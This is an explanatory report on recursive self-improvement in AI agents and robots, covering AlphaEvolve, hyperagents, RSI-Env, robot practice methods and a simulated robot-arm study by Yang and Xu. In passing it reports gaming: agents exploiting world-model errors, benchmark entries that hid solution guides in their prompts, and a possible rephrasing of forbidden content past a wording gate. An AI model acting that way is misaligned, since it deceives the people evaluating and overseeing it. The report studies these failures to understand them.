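AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also mutates, tests and selects code, but it works on programs that people give it rather than on its own code. The user supplies a description of the goal, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. Language models write variations on the better programs, and the system runs these and adds the best to the pool of candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection rules also preserve variety, for example by letting groups of programs evolve separately on "islands".

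Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve had been in use for over a year and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that AlphaEvolve also achieved a 23 per cent speedup in a kernel, a small piece of code that runs constantly on the chips, used to train Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

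Schmid calls the Gemini result a recursive loop because a model is improving the code that trains it. That is fair, but the loop is weak. If the kernel took up 5 per cent of training time, making it 23 per cent faster would shorten training by only about 1 per cent. The saving would make further savings easier to find only by freeing a little computing power.

People still do much of the work of deciding what to optimise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

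### Better agents and better improvers

Liu and colleagues use "improver" for what Zhou and colleagues call the improvement procedure, and they also warn that better agents don't prove a better improver. In Schmid's example, an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 editing the harness around Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The model then solved 79 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work, up from 69, but nobody showed that the updated system was better at finding its next improvement.

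In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same agent solves coding tasks and edits its own code, on the assumption that getting better at the first makes it better at the second. This assumption works only for coding, since there is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poetry to get better at editing its own code. The agents also could not change the step that determined what to improve.

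*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore made the improver editable. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including the meta agent. The researchers kept the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine and ran the new system on two tasks at once: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

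On held-out papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. On a robot task that the system had not practised, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these tasks did almost as well, and the differences were not statistically significant.

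The more important experiment tested the meta agents' ability to improve other agents. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents from these runs and gave each 50 rounds to improve an agent at a new task, which was grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The original meta agent got the same starting agent and number of rounds. Its median gain was zero, compared with 62 percentage points for the evolved meta agents. Transferring only the task agent gave a gain of 10 points. The evolved meta agents had acquired a memory and a way to track which edits had helped, both of which are useful for almost any task.

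This is close to the matched comparison that recursive self-improvement requires, and the improver passed. But the original meta agent failed partly because it couldn't fix the answer format, which exaggerates the difference. The advantage also didn't keep growing when both systems could edit themselves for 200 rounds. The one with a head start reached 64 per cent and the one without reached 61, a difference that could easily be chance. The head start saved time, but there is no sign that it made improvement accelerate. The researchers say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

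Other systems from 2026 apply the same idea to written instructions. A "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a type of task, and a "meta-skill" contains instructions for revising skills. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) revises skills on a fast cycle and the meta-skill on a slower one. The paper argues that a skill may score well today but belong to a line whose meta-skill produces poor successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related approach, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. This measure provides a little of the assurance of long-term benefit that the original Gödel machine got from its proofs.

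*You Live More Than Once* (2026) points out that a flaw in the process that writes skills will keep producing the same defect, so repairing each skill separately wastes effort. Its system also revises the process, and it built better collections of skills than systems with a fixed process. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) directly tested the value of a meta-skill, which is advice on how to revise. After five rounds of self-revision, every model with a meta-skill scored higher than the same model without one. Self-revision without a meta-skill helped little and was unstable. These results show that the advice is useful, although they don't show that a system can keep improving it.

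In all these experiments, the system does not control the final test. Schmid argues that recursion is therefore still missing, because a recursively improving system would also have to make its own tests harder without learning to cheat them. This definition seems too strict, since I. J. Good's argument requires only that machines get better at designing machines, which a fixed test can measure. But Schmid does identify a practical limit. Once an agent passes nearly every test, the scores can no longer guide its edits.

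### RSI-Env

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let a system change both its harness and its weights. The system started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and a very simple harness. It had up to ten rounds of three hours each to run experiments, edit code, create training data and train the model. Each accepted version took over the work of improving the system. A separate controller, which the system couldn't edit, ran the services and the final tests. It accepted any update that worked technically, whether or not the update improved performance.

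In one run, the only goal was to use knowledge more accurately, and the system didn't know which benchmarks the researchers would use. It began at 82 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It rewrote its harness, which raised the score to 85 per cent. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, reaching 88 per cent. Since SimpleQA played no part in choosing the updates, this is a better held-out test than most. The other benchmarks show what happened to the rest of the system's abilities:

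| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 12.4% | 5.6% |

The system was instructed to preserve its other abilities, but it lost 12 points in science and more than half of its already low score on computer tasks. Testing only on SimpleQA would not have revealed these losses.

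Qu and colleagues call the run sustained recursive improvement. An updated system did make the next update, but two steps of three points is a short sequence and doesn't show that the improver got better. To test that, the researchers would have had to give the original system the same time to train the model and compare the results. They also tried two stronger outside models as fixed improvers. GPT-5.6 Sol raised SimpleQA to 86.6 per cent in about an hour and a quarter, while the self-improving system took almost 28 hours to reach 88 per cent. GPT-6 Astra produced no gain.

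Qu and colleagues also ran versions in which the system knew its target benchmark and could request its score. This is a small test of whether outside feedback makes self-improvement more effective, although all the systems could run code and see the results. The system with feedback reached 18.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 60.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 14.6 and 53.3 for one that had only a general goal of getting better at such tasks. These differences may be noise, since each setting was run only once and AIME has only 30 problems. On SimpleQA, the system with feedback fell to 65.6 per cent, more than 16 points below where it started. That drop is harder to dismiss, and it means that access to a reliable score did not stop the system from making itself much worse at the task being scored.

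## Robots that learn from their own practice, and what practice costs

The software agents in the previous section could repeat a test whenever they had the computing power, and every test began from a clean copy of the files. When a robot practises on real objects, however, each attempt takes as long as the task itself, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. The robot does find out what its movements did to the objects, which it can't learn from text.

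### How practice becomes a lasting gain

Most current robots start with imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and a model learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar camera images. Many of these models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take images and a written instruction and output movement commands. Imitation can at best match the demonstrations, so researchers add practice:

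1. The robot attempts the task and records what it saw and did.
2. A person, a sensor or another model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A person or the robot resets the scene.
4. Training makes the actions that led to success more likely.
5. The new version attempts fresh trials, and the team keeps it if it does better.

The scene has to be reset between attempts, a step that is easy to overlook. If a reset fails and nobody notices, the next attempt starts from the wrong state and enters the training data under a false label. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to automate resets. HALTER records how the objects were arranged, plans a series of learned skills to restore that arrangement, and calls a person if a check fails. In ENPIRE, coding agents write the reset routine before training starts. This takes fewer resources to run,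 but it only covers situations the agents planned for. FIND avoids resets by choosing a next task that is possible in the current scene, so a robot that has just put a cup in a box might practise taking it out. People still have to pick up objects that fall over or fall off the table.

### Practice on real robots

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, removed the need for a person to score each attempt. They started with PaLI, a Google model with 3 billion weights that had learned from images and text on the web. Using human demonstrations, they trained it to copy the demonstrators' actions and to predict how many time steps remained until the robot reached its goal. That prediction then supplied the reward. If d(o) is the predicted number of remaining steps when the robot observes o, an action that leads from o to o′ earns

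reward = d(o) − d(o′)

Suppose the robot has to push a blue block to a red one. If a push cuts the predicted number of steps left from 40 to 35, the robot gets a reward of 5. If the block then slips away and the prediction rises to 45, the reward is -10. The system counts the attempt as a success once the prediction is close to zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues froze the copy of the model that made these predictions, so that practice could not change how attempts were scored.

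Three or four robot stations ran for about 20 hours, with one operator looking after all of them. The operator reset a station when a block fell off the table or when the blocks had not been shuffled for five minutes. The success rate rose from about 62 per cent to about 87 per cent, although practice added only about 3 per cent to the number of episodes in the full set of demonstrations. Robots trained on a fifth of the demonstrations that then practised did far better than robots trained on four-fifths that did not practise.

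A simulated version of the task allowed a more direct comparison between practice and extra demonstrations. Ten per cent more robot time, spent on practice, raised the success rate from 45 to 75 per cent. Eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 per cent. Practice therefore raised the success rate by twice as much, using one-seventieth of the extra robot time.

The team also replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. A careless push makes a banana spin instead of moving it forward. After about eight hours of practice on two stations, the success rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. Nobody had shown them how to do this, which is good evidence that practice provided information the demonstrations lacked.

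The judge in these experiments was a copy of the same model, as it was in the self-rewarding language models. But it judged camera images taken after the robot had acted, which showed where the blocks had actually ended up. The judge also depended heavily on what PaLI had learned from the web. With few demonstrations, a judge without that training produced hardly any improvement. This supports Foster-McBride's view that large-scale training and grounding complement each other.

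Pushing objects around a table is simple, though. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, covers longer jobs, including folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. In its method, RECAP, people label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function V, then learns to predict how many steps remain, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.

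RECAP uses the value function to work out which actions helped. Each step costs 1, and the advantage A of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function had predicted:

A = −N + V(after N steps) − V(now)

If the value function predicts another 100 steps, V is −100. If it predicts only 30 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. RECAP labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always positive. It then trains the VLA on both kinds of action along with their labels. When the robot is deployed, the system gives the VLA the "positive" label, and it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

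Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, a robot learning to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

Amin and colleagues also tracked the gains round by round. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and ended up completing 50 per cent more items per hour. Each round of box assembly took 600 attempts without help and 360 with human corrections, or 160 robot-hours at ten minutes an attempt. Boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have rejected the first round of box assembly, and would also have discarded the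 ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

Each round of RECAP starts again from the original pre-trained model and trains it on all the data so far, which helps prevent drift. The robots therefore accumulate experience, but the second round uses the same learning method as the first. The same is true of the block-pushing robots. Practice clearly made both sets of robots better at their tasks, but it did not improve how they learn. RECAP also still needed people to label, correct and reset the attempts.

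### Practice in virtual worlds

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 needs even less human help, but it has no physical body. It is a version of the Gemini model that plays 3D video games, seeing only the screen and acting through a keyboard and mouse. It first learned mostly from recordings of human players. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) then let it practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not been trained on. One Gemini model set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from video on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trained the agent on its scored attempts.

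The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and these scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which a person gave the instructions. The agent that had practised progressed much further in the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

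The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds on request. SIMA 2 practised finding things in city scenes, and its scores on those tasks often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. This is an early sign that an agent can learn useful skills in a world generated by another AI. But the skills were mainly navigation, and Gemini was again the judge.

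### Agents that rewrite a robot's tools

In RECAP and the block-pushing experiments, practice changed the robot's weights. Much of the work from 2026 changes the harness instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in software. A general-purpose model controls the robot by writing code or giving commands, and it revises its tools and instructions after studying failed attempts. Dong and colleagues estimate that the share of robotics papers on such agents grew from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 4.5 per cent in October.

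As of 1 December 2026, the top ten entries on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, all used such agents. The leader, HexaShell, succeeded on 87.5 per cent of tasks, about twice the 43.4 per cent of the best VLA. Dong and colleagues class HexaShell as self-improving because a coding agent revises its tools using records of earlier attempts.

But RoboDojo favours tasks that need reasoning, such as arranging digits into the largest possible number. On its precision tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 4 per cent, compared with 16.75 per cent for DM0.5, the highest-ranked public VLA or similar policy. The organisers also found solution guides and fixed target coordinates in the prompts of top agent entries, which they now mark as breaking the rules. The simulator can also pause while the model computes. In one evaluation, 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes to compute.

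Some agents also carry what they learn to new tasks. ASPIRE repairs robot programs in simulation and stores the lessons in a library. Zhou and colleagues point out that a library built from short tasks also worked on long tasks that ASPIRE had never attempted and that required combining skills in new ways. ENPIRE's agents rewrite the code that trains a real robot, which brings ENPIRE closer than ASPIRE to changing the improvement procedure. However, in the pin-insertion experiment that Zhou and colleagues examined, ENPIRE trained and tested on the same task.

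### How far robots have got

Zhou and colleagues' scale grades robots by what they change and how far the gain reaches:

| What the robot changes | Gain on the same task | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| How it performs tasks | L1 | L3 |
| How it improves, as well | L2 | L4 |

L0 covers systems that keep no changes of their own, or that depend on people to label or correct attempts while they improve. L5 covers L4 systems in which each revised improvement procedure beats the previous one in the matched comparison described earlier.

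Here, "other tasks" means tasks that need different skills, or the same skills in a different order. Picking up a cup from a table and picking one up from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking the cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot also has to open the door. Under this definition, a team can't claim a general gain just because its robot still succeeds when the cup is moved a few inches.

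Under these rules, the block-pushing robots would be at L1. RECAP would be at L0 because people label its attempts, even though it has some of the most useful results. That makes sense for measuring how much a robot can improve without people, but it puts RECAP at the same level as a robot that learns nothing.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, avoid this problem by recording human help separately. Their scale has four levels:

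- L0: the robot adapts during an attempt and then loses the change.
- L1: it keeps a gain for later attempts.
- L2: it revises its improvement procedure and uses the revised version.
- L3: a controlled comparison shows that the revised procedure is better.

RECAP would reach L1 on this scale. The scale's main advantage is that it separates changing the procedure from showing that the change helped. Dong and colleagues' tables label several systems "recursive", including ASPIRE, because those systems change their improvement process. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no system they surveyed has shown physical recursive self-improvement. These findings are compatible because a changed process may be no better than the old one. Dong and colleagues also say that only a comparison with the old process can show recursion, and that few studies make a matched comparison.

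### What it costs to check one update

One reason such comparisons are rare is that they take so many trials. Robots fail partly by chance, so a version that succeeds in 7 of 10 trials may be no better than one that succeeds in 6. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the usual statistical standards, which allow a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing a 70 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one requires n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 trials per version. At two minutes a trial, testing both versions takes about 24 hours on one robot, or 2.4 hours on ten.

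| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per version | One robot | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 85% | 46 | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 98 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 29 hours | 3 hours |
| 95% and 97.5% | 900 | 60 hours | 6 hours |

Large early gains, like those of the block-pushing robots, take few trials to confirm, but halving the size of a gain roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Reliability also gets harder to check as it improves. Confirming that an update has halved the failure rate takes about twice as many trials when the robot starts at 5 per cent failures as when it starts at 10. A self-improving robot may therefore need more time to check each update as its gains shrink.

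Teams can reduce these numbers by testing both versions from the same starting positions, or by stopping early when one is clearly ahead. But the table leaves out resets. If each reset takes a minute, the 24 hours become about 35. The table also covers only one skill, and a careful team would check that the robot hadn't lost any others.

Testing whether the improvement procedure has got better takes much more robot time, because each procedure has to train robots before anyone can compare them. One practice run of the block-pushing robots used 60 to 80 station-hours. Three runs each with the old and new procedures would take 360 to 480 station-hours, before any final tests. By contrast, the hyperagent experiment could give each frozen improver 50 rounds on a new task because everything ran in software.

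### Faster ways to practise

The simplest way to speed up practice is to use more robots. Fleets keep all the realism of physical practice, and their experience can go into one shared model. Han and colleagues describe a system, Learning While Deploying, that pools data from multiple robots as they work. But fleets cost money, take up floor space and need people to maintain them. They also can't shorten a single attempt. If a box takes ten minutes to assemble, ten robots can assemble ten boxes at once, but the result of each attempt still takes ten minutes to arrive.

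Physics simulators avoid this limit. They calculate how objects move, and a program can reset them instantly and run many copies in parallel. But they lose accuracy, especially about friction, weight and contact. Dong and colleagues report that software for building simulated scenes routinely matches the shapes of real objects, but mostly assumes their physical properties or just checks that they are plausible. In clinic rooms that researchers rebuilt from photographs, moving a device slightly could change whether a robot arm could reach the device's screen, even though the room looked much the same.

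Ghasemipour and colleagues tested transfer from reality to simulation. A model trained on demonstrations from the real table succeeded about 62 per cent of the time there, but only about 22 per cent of the time in a simulator of the same set-up. Practice in the simulator raised the success rate there to 59 per cent, with only about 3 per cent more episodes. The researchers expect transfer from simulation to reality to work similarly well. The result suggests that a short period of practice in a new setting can close much of the performance gap, at least for pushing blocks.

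Simulators can also mislead by leaving out time or the robot's body. Dong and colleagues give three recent examples:

- In RT-Safe, agents completed about as many tasks when the simulated world kept moving as when it paused for them to think. But collisions rose 12-fold, and the share of runs completed without a safety problem fell from 19.8 to 0.7 per cent.
- In Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks involving movement when the world paused, and 17 in real time.
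- In Robots' Last Exam, the best of nine models completed 31 per cent of workplace jobs using grippers that floated freely. When the grippers belonged to a two-armed robot, no model completed any.

Newer simulators do better because they copy particular places and are checked against recordings. Vid2Sid compares videos of simulated and real motion and keeps the physical settings that produce the closest match. Agentic RSR rebuilds a workspace from video and develops the robot's behaviour inside the copy. The robot's real success rate is close to its simulated one. Such systems still need real recordings, so they reduce the physical experience required but don't eliminate it.

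A robot can also learn the simulator itself, which is then called a world model. As the robot acts, a network learns to predict the result of each action. The robot practises inside those predictions, then tries its new behaviour in the real world and collects more data for the network. DreamerV3, an agent by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, used this approach to find diamonds in Minecraft without copying human players. DayDreamer applied an earlier version to physical robots, and a four-legged one learned to walk in about an hour.

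Learning from a world model's predictions saves physical trials, but the errors add up. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 100-step prediction has only a 37 per cent chance of being right throughout. A worse problem, described by Han and colleagues, is that as the robot improves, it may reach situations where the model has little data, and training may reward it for exploiting the model's mistakes. This is specification gaming again, with the world model as the flawed measure. Some systems discard imagined attempts that look unreliable or give them less weight. But imagined practice cannot teach the robot about a physical property that is missing from the model's data.

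For this reason, Zhou and colleagues don't count a change as physically grounded if it comes only from a learned world model. By that standard, SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 was not physically grounded, however realistic the scenes looked. The standard does accept physics simulators, though they too are approximate. This distinction is somewhat arbitrary, since a good world model may turn out to predict a real kitchen better than a bad simulator does. How often real outcomes are used to correct the model matters more than which kind of model it is.

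### More information, but slower rounds

Robots learn faster when they practice physically than when they only imitate. The robots learned far more from an hour of pushing blocks than from an hour of extra demonstrations, and they learned something from the banana that no demonstration contained. Grounding therefore speeds up improvement in physical skills by adding information.

Physical practice also means that each round of improvement has to happen in real time. The Lean self-play system ran for 200 rounds and the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80, while RECAP ran for two. Even if each physical round brings a larger gain, compounding takes many rounds, and the later ones take longer to verify.

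The likely compromise is to search for improvements in simulators and world models and test only the most promising changes on real robots. If a simulator rejects nine bad changes out of ten, the robots have far fewer to test. Each verified update still takes at least as long as its checks on real robots, and the simulator needs fresh data whenever the robot starts doing something new. A larger fleet would shorten these checks, but extra robots are an outside input, like extra chips. They would be part of a self-sustaining loop only if robots built them, as Schmidhuber expects, and none of the systems described here comes close to that.

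## A test of recursive improvement on a simulated robot arm

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) directly tests whether a grounded system can get better at improving itself. The study simulated a robot arm and let it change only a short text, which made it practical to compare two improvement procedures.

### Rules, facts and a gate

The robot is a six-jointed arm with a two-finger gripper, and it runs in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. A language model, DeepSeek-flash, controls it through nine tools that measure the scene, report the arm's state or move the arm and gripper. There is no ready-made command for picking something up, so the model has to combine basic moves. Its weights stay frozen. Only two lists in its harness can change:

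- Rules describe general behaviour, such as scanning the table once before moving anything. There can be at most 12, and they can't contain numbers, colours or the names of objects or tasks.
- Facts describe the robot's body and tools, and they can contain numbers. One gives the arm's reach as 0.12 to 0.46 metres. Every number must appear in a tool result that the fact cites.

Each round of improvement works like this:

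1. The robot attempts 24 training tasks.
2. A language model called the proposer reads the records of the failures, along with the three most economical successes. It then writes new rules and facts, following a "method text" on how to learn from failures.
3. A program called the gate drops any fact whose numbers lack a source. If the rules break the restrictions, the proposer gets up to two more tries.
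4. The robot attempts 24 validation tasks three times with the old harness and three times with the new one. The new harness replaces the old if it passes at least three more of the 72 attempts and touches the table no more often.

Step 4 would pass a change with no real effect about 28 per cent of the time, so Yang and Xu measured the gains on other tasks. Training and validation used six families of tasks, such as sorting objects, and the tests used eleven families that appeared in neither, such as building a tower. Each test set had 33 tasks, and the robot attempted each task three times, making 99 attempts per set.

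Yang and Xu also limited how many requests the model could make per task. Each turn counts as one request, even if it runs a script that makes several tool calls. With no limit, the starting harness solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks, which left almost nothing to improve. With a limit of 14 requests per task, it solved 30, so they used that limit.

### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

Yang and Xu wrote three versions of the procedure. The first never accepted a change. The table shows how many attempts the robot passed with the harnesses from the other two:

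| Harness | First test set (of 99) | Second test set (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 42 | 33 |
| With a human-written description of the body | 48 | 43 |
| Baseline that keeps every lesson | 24 | 23 |
| Version 2, first run | 84 | 73 |
| Version 2, second run | 60 | not run |
| Version 3, first run | 79 | 73 |
| Version 3, second run | 77 | 71 |
| Version 3, with DeepSeek-flash as proposer | 77 | not run |

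The improved harnesses passed 18 to 42 more attempts than the starting harness on the first set, which is enough for L3 on Zhou and colleagues' scale for robots. A stronger model was the proposer in most runs, but the last row shows that the robot's own model could do the job about as well.

Yang and Xu redesigned the procedure between versions after seeing test results, so some of the improvement is due to them. The cleanest evidence comes from six later runs in which they did not change the procedure. Four of those runs gained 24 to 42 passes on the first set, and the other two kept the starting harness. Five of the eleven test families also resemble training families. On the other six families, the two main runs of version 3 still gained 15 and 14 passes out of 54 on the second set.

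The baseline started from the same training attempts and used the same proposer, but it kept every lesson the proposer wrote. It improved for two rounds and then collapsed, ending 18 passes below the starting harness. In the third round, its test score halved while its training score kept rising. Its lessons had begun to name particular training tasks and specify fixed heights that suited particular scenes. Feedback from the simulator was therefore not enough to produce lasting improvement.

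It is less clear which safeguard prevented the same collapse in the full procedure. The baseline lacked the gate, the validation, the memory of earlier attempts and the advice to save requests. When Yang and Xu removed only the validation check, the run still reached 70 passes. When they removed the ban on numbers in rules and the requirement to cite measurements, it reached 76, about the same as the full procedure. These were single runs, but there is no sign in them that citing measurements improved performance.

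The study also didn't include a version that learned without the simulator, so it shows that one grounded system improved but not whether grounding is necessary.

### What the robot learned

The robot mostly learned to use fewer requests. With four of the improved harnesses, it made at least as many tool calls per task as before, but it needed only 9.5 to 10.9 requests instead of 12.7. The number of attempts that ran out of requests fell from 57 to between 13 and 21. The most important rule was to put a whole pick-and-place movement into one request instead of checking the result of each step.

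In one test, the simulator knocked the top cube off a tower that the robot was building. With an improved harness, the robot noticed and rebuilt the tower, making 27 tool calls in 6 requests. With the starting harness, it made 25 tool calls in 13 requests and ran out of requests before it could repair the tower.

Knowledge of the robot's body mattered much less. A human-written description of it added only 6 passes on the first test set and 10 on the second. But the experiment was almost bound to favour saving requests, because every failure of the starting harness on the first test set came from running out of them, and the method text included an instruction to save them. So the result doesn't show that robots in general have little to learn about their bodies.

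With a limit of 20 requests instead of 14, the starting harness rose to 68 passes and three improved harnesses reached 83 to 89. Their lead shrank but was still 15 to 21 passes, so it didn't come only from fitting the work into 14 requests. The two main harnesses from version 3 saved no time, averaging 52 and 56 seconds per attempt, compared with 52 for the starting harness.

The gain also depended on the model. When Yang and Xu gave one improved harness to a Qwen model, the model's score fell from 21 passes to 13. Qwen followed the instruction to descend in a single movement but miscalculated the height, so the software rejected 108 moves, up from 14. Qwen also didn't group its tool calls, the practice that had produced the gain.

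Other studies of harnesses disagree about how common this is. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered another's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points, though it raised a weaker model's by 24.5. *VERSE* (2026) found that coding harnesses gave almost no benefit on average after the model was changed. Fixes for common tool errors carried over, but fixes for one model's quirks did not. But in *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with one model helped all six other models tested. A system that improves only its harness may therefore lose some of its progress whenever it gets a new model.

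Most of the robot's gain came from the first one or two accepted changes. After that, new candidates were about as good as the current harness, and the procedure rejected them. The scores rose quickly and then levelled off, so progress slowed rather than accelerated.

### Rewriting the method

Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the method text, part of its improvement procedure. DeepSeek-flash read the current method and the records of what that method had produced, then wrote a new method. The system tried each new method in two short improvement runs and tested the resulting harnesses on another set of tasks from the training families. It kept a new method only if its harnesses did clearly better and were no less safe.

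The first attempt produced three new methods, and the system rejected them all. The original method's harnesses had passed 117 of 144 attempts, and the new methods' harnesses passed 110 to 112. All three methods consisted largely of operating instructions for this arm, such as how high to hover and how to lift, which belong in the rules and facts. The method was supposed to explain how to learn from failure, which should apply to any robot.

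Yang and Xu suggest that this drift was the easiest way to score well, because methods were judged on tasks from the same families as the training tasks. But the new methods scored slightly worse even on those tasks.

For the second try, Yang and Xu added a gate that rejected any method mentioning this robot's tools, body parts, objects or motions. The system adopted one of the three new methods, which passed 112 attempts, compared with 83 for the original. This method groups failures by the kind of request each one wasted and fixes the biggest recurring cause first. The system then tried to improve on it, but the next version passed only 101.

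The new method may have won only because the original was unlucky. The original scored 117 in the first attempt but only 83 in the second, although its wording had barely changed, and one of its two runs in the second attempt produced a poor harness. The gate checks wording, not meaning, and the new method still contains advice on how to act, such as grouping independent tool calls. A more capable model might get robot-specific instructions past the gate by rephrasing them.

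### The old method against the new

To find out whether the new method was really better, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the starting harness, with the same budget. They then tested the results on the unfamiliar task families:

| Run | Original method, first set | New method, first set | Original method, second set | New method, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 79 | 33 | 81 |
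| 2 | 82 | 84 | 72 | 75 |
| 3 | 42 | 66 | 33 | 58 |
| Total (of 297) | 166 | 229 | 138 | 214 |

Such matched comparisons are rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure. Only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with the same budget.

The new method's totals are much better because the original method kept the starting harness in two runs, where its candidates touched the table during validation or improved too little. In its one successful run, the original method reached 82 passes on the first set, a higher score than in two of the new method's three runs. The new method may be more reliable, but there is no sign that it produces better harnesses when both methods succeed.

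Three runs per method are also too few to provide strong evidence on their own. If the methods were equally good, chance alone would determine which scores went to which method. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six scores to the new method. On the first test set, 3 of the 20 give the new method a result at least as good as its actual one, so p = 0.15. On the second set, 2 of the 20 do, so p = 0.10. Even if every run of the new method had beaten every run of the original, p would have been 0.05.

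Yang and Xu had committed in advance to a different test of the gain, which used the 297 attempts in each total as its evidence, and the new method passed it. The attempts show fairly precisely how good these particular harnesses are, but they are little help in predicting what the next run of either method would produce. Yang and Xu therefore added the comparison of runs, and they conclude that the new method's advantage is unresolved.

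### A hazard the tools could not measure

Before the final comparison, Yang and Xu also set a safety criterion that the new method's harnesses must not touch the table more often than the original method's. The original method's harnesses never touched it, but one of the new method's harnesses touched it twice. The new method therefore failed the safety criterion, and Yang and Xu don't claim safe, verified recursive improvement (L5).

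Two contacts from one harness are weak evidence that the new method is more dangerous. Two of the original method's three runs had kept the starting harness. With that harness, the robot ran out of requests more often, so it made fewer of the grasps and placements in which contact can happen. Fixing the criterion in advance still mattered, because the contacts would have been easy to explain away afterwards.

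Across all their experiments, Yang and Xu recorded seven table contacts on the test tasks, all with improved harnesses. They replayed the contacts and found that the rear of the right finger had touched the table first each time. That part extends 12 millimetres below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down. In six cases, the model had moved the fingertip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left almost no clearance, and closing the gripper was enough to cause contact. In the seventh, the gripper was tilted.

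The tools report only the position of the tip, so no tool result contains the 12-millimetre difference. The gate would reject a fact about it, even a correct one. The proposer could detect that an attempt had been unsafe and could have written a rule to leave more room, but nothing showed how much was enough.

Validation was unlikely to solve the problem either. The harness with two contacts made them in 198 test attempts, a rate of about 1 in 100. At that rate, a harness has roughly an even chance of completing 72 validation attempts without touching the table.

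In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents spent 123 rounds improving a simulated household robot. At first the robot couldn't find its targets, which were out of view, and the agents kept adjusting the wrong thing. After Wang corrected the evaluator to report that no camera could see the target, the agents built a working search skill. Even with better feedback, the robot never managed its main task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, although many changes had passed their tests.

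Acting in the world can correct a system only if the feedback reveals what went wrong. Yang and Xu recommend putting the clearance limit in the software that moves the arm, where the improvement procedure can't change it. This would prevent the known hazard, but someone had to identify that hazard before a limit could be set.

### What a decisive repeat would need

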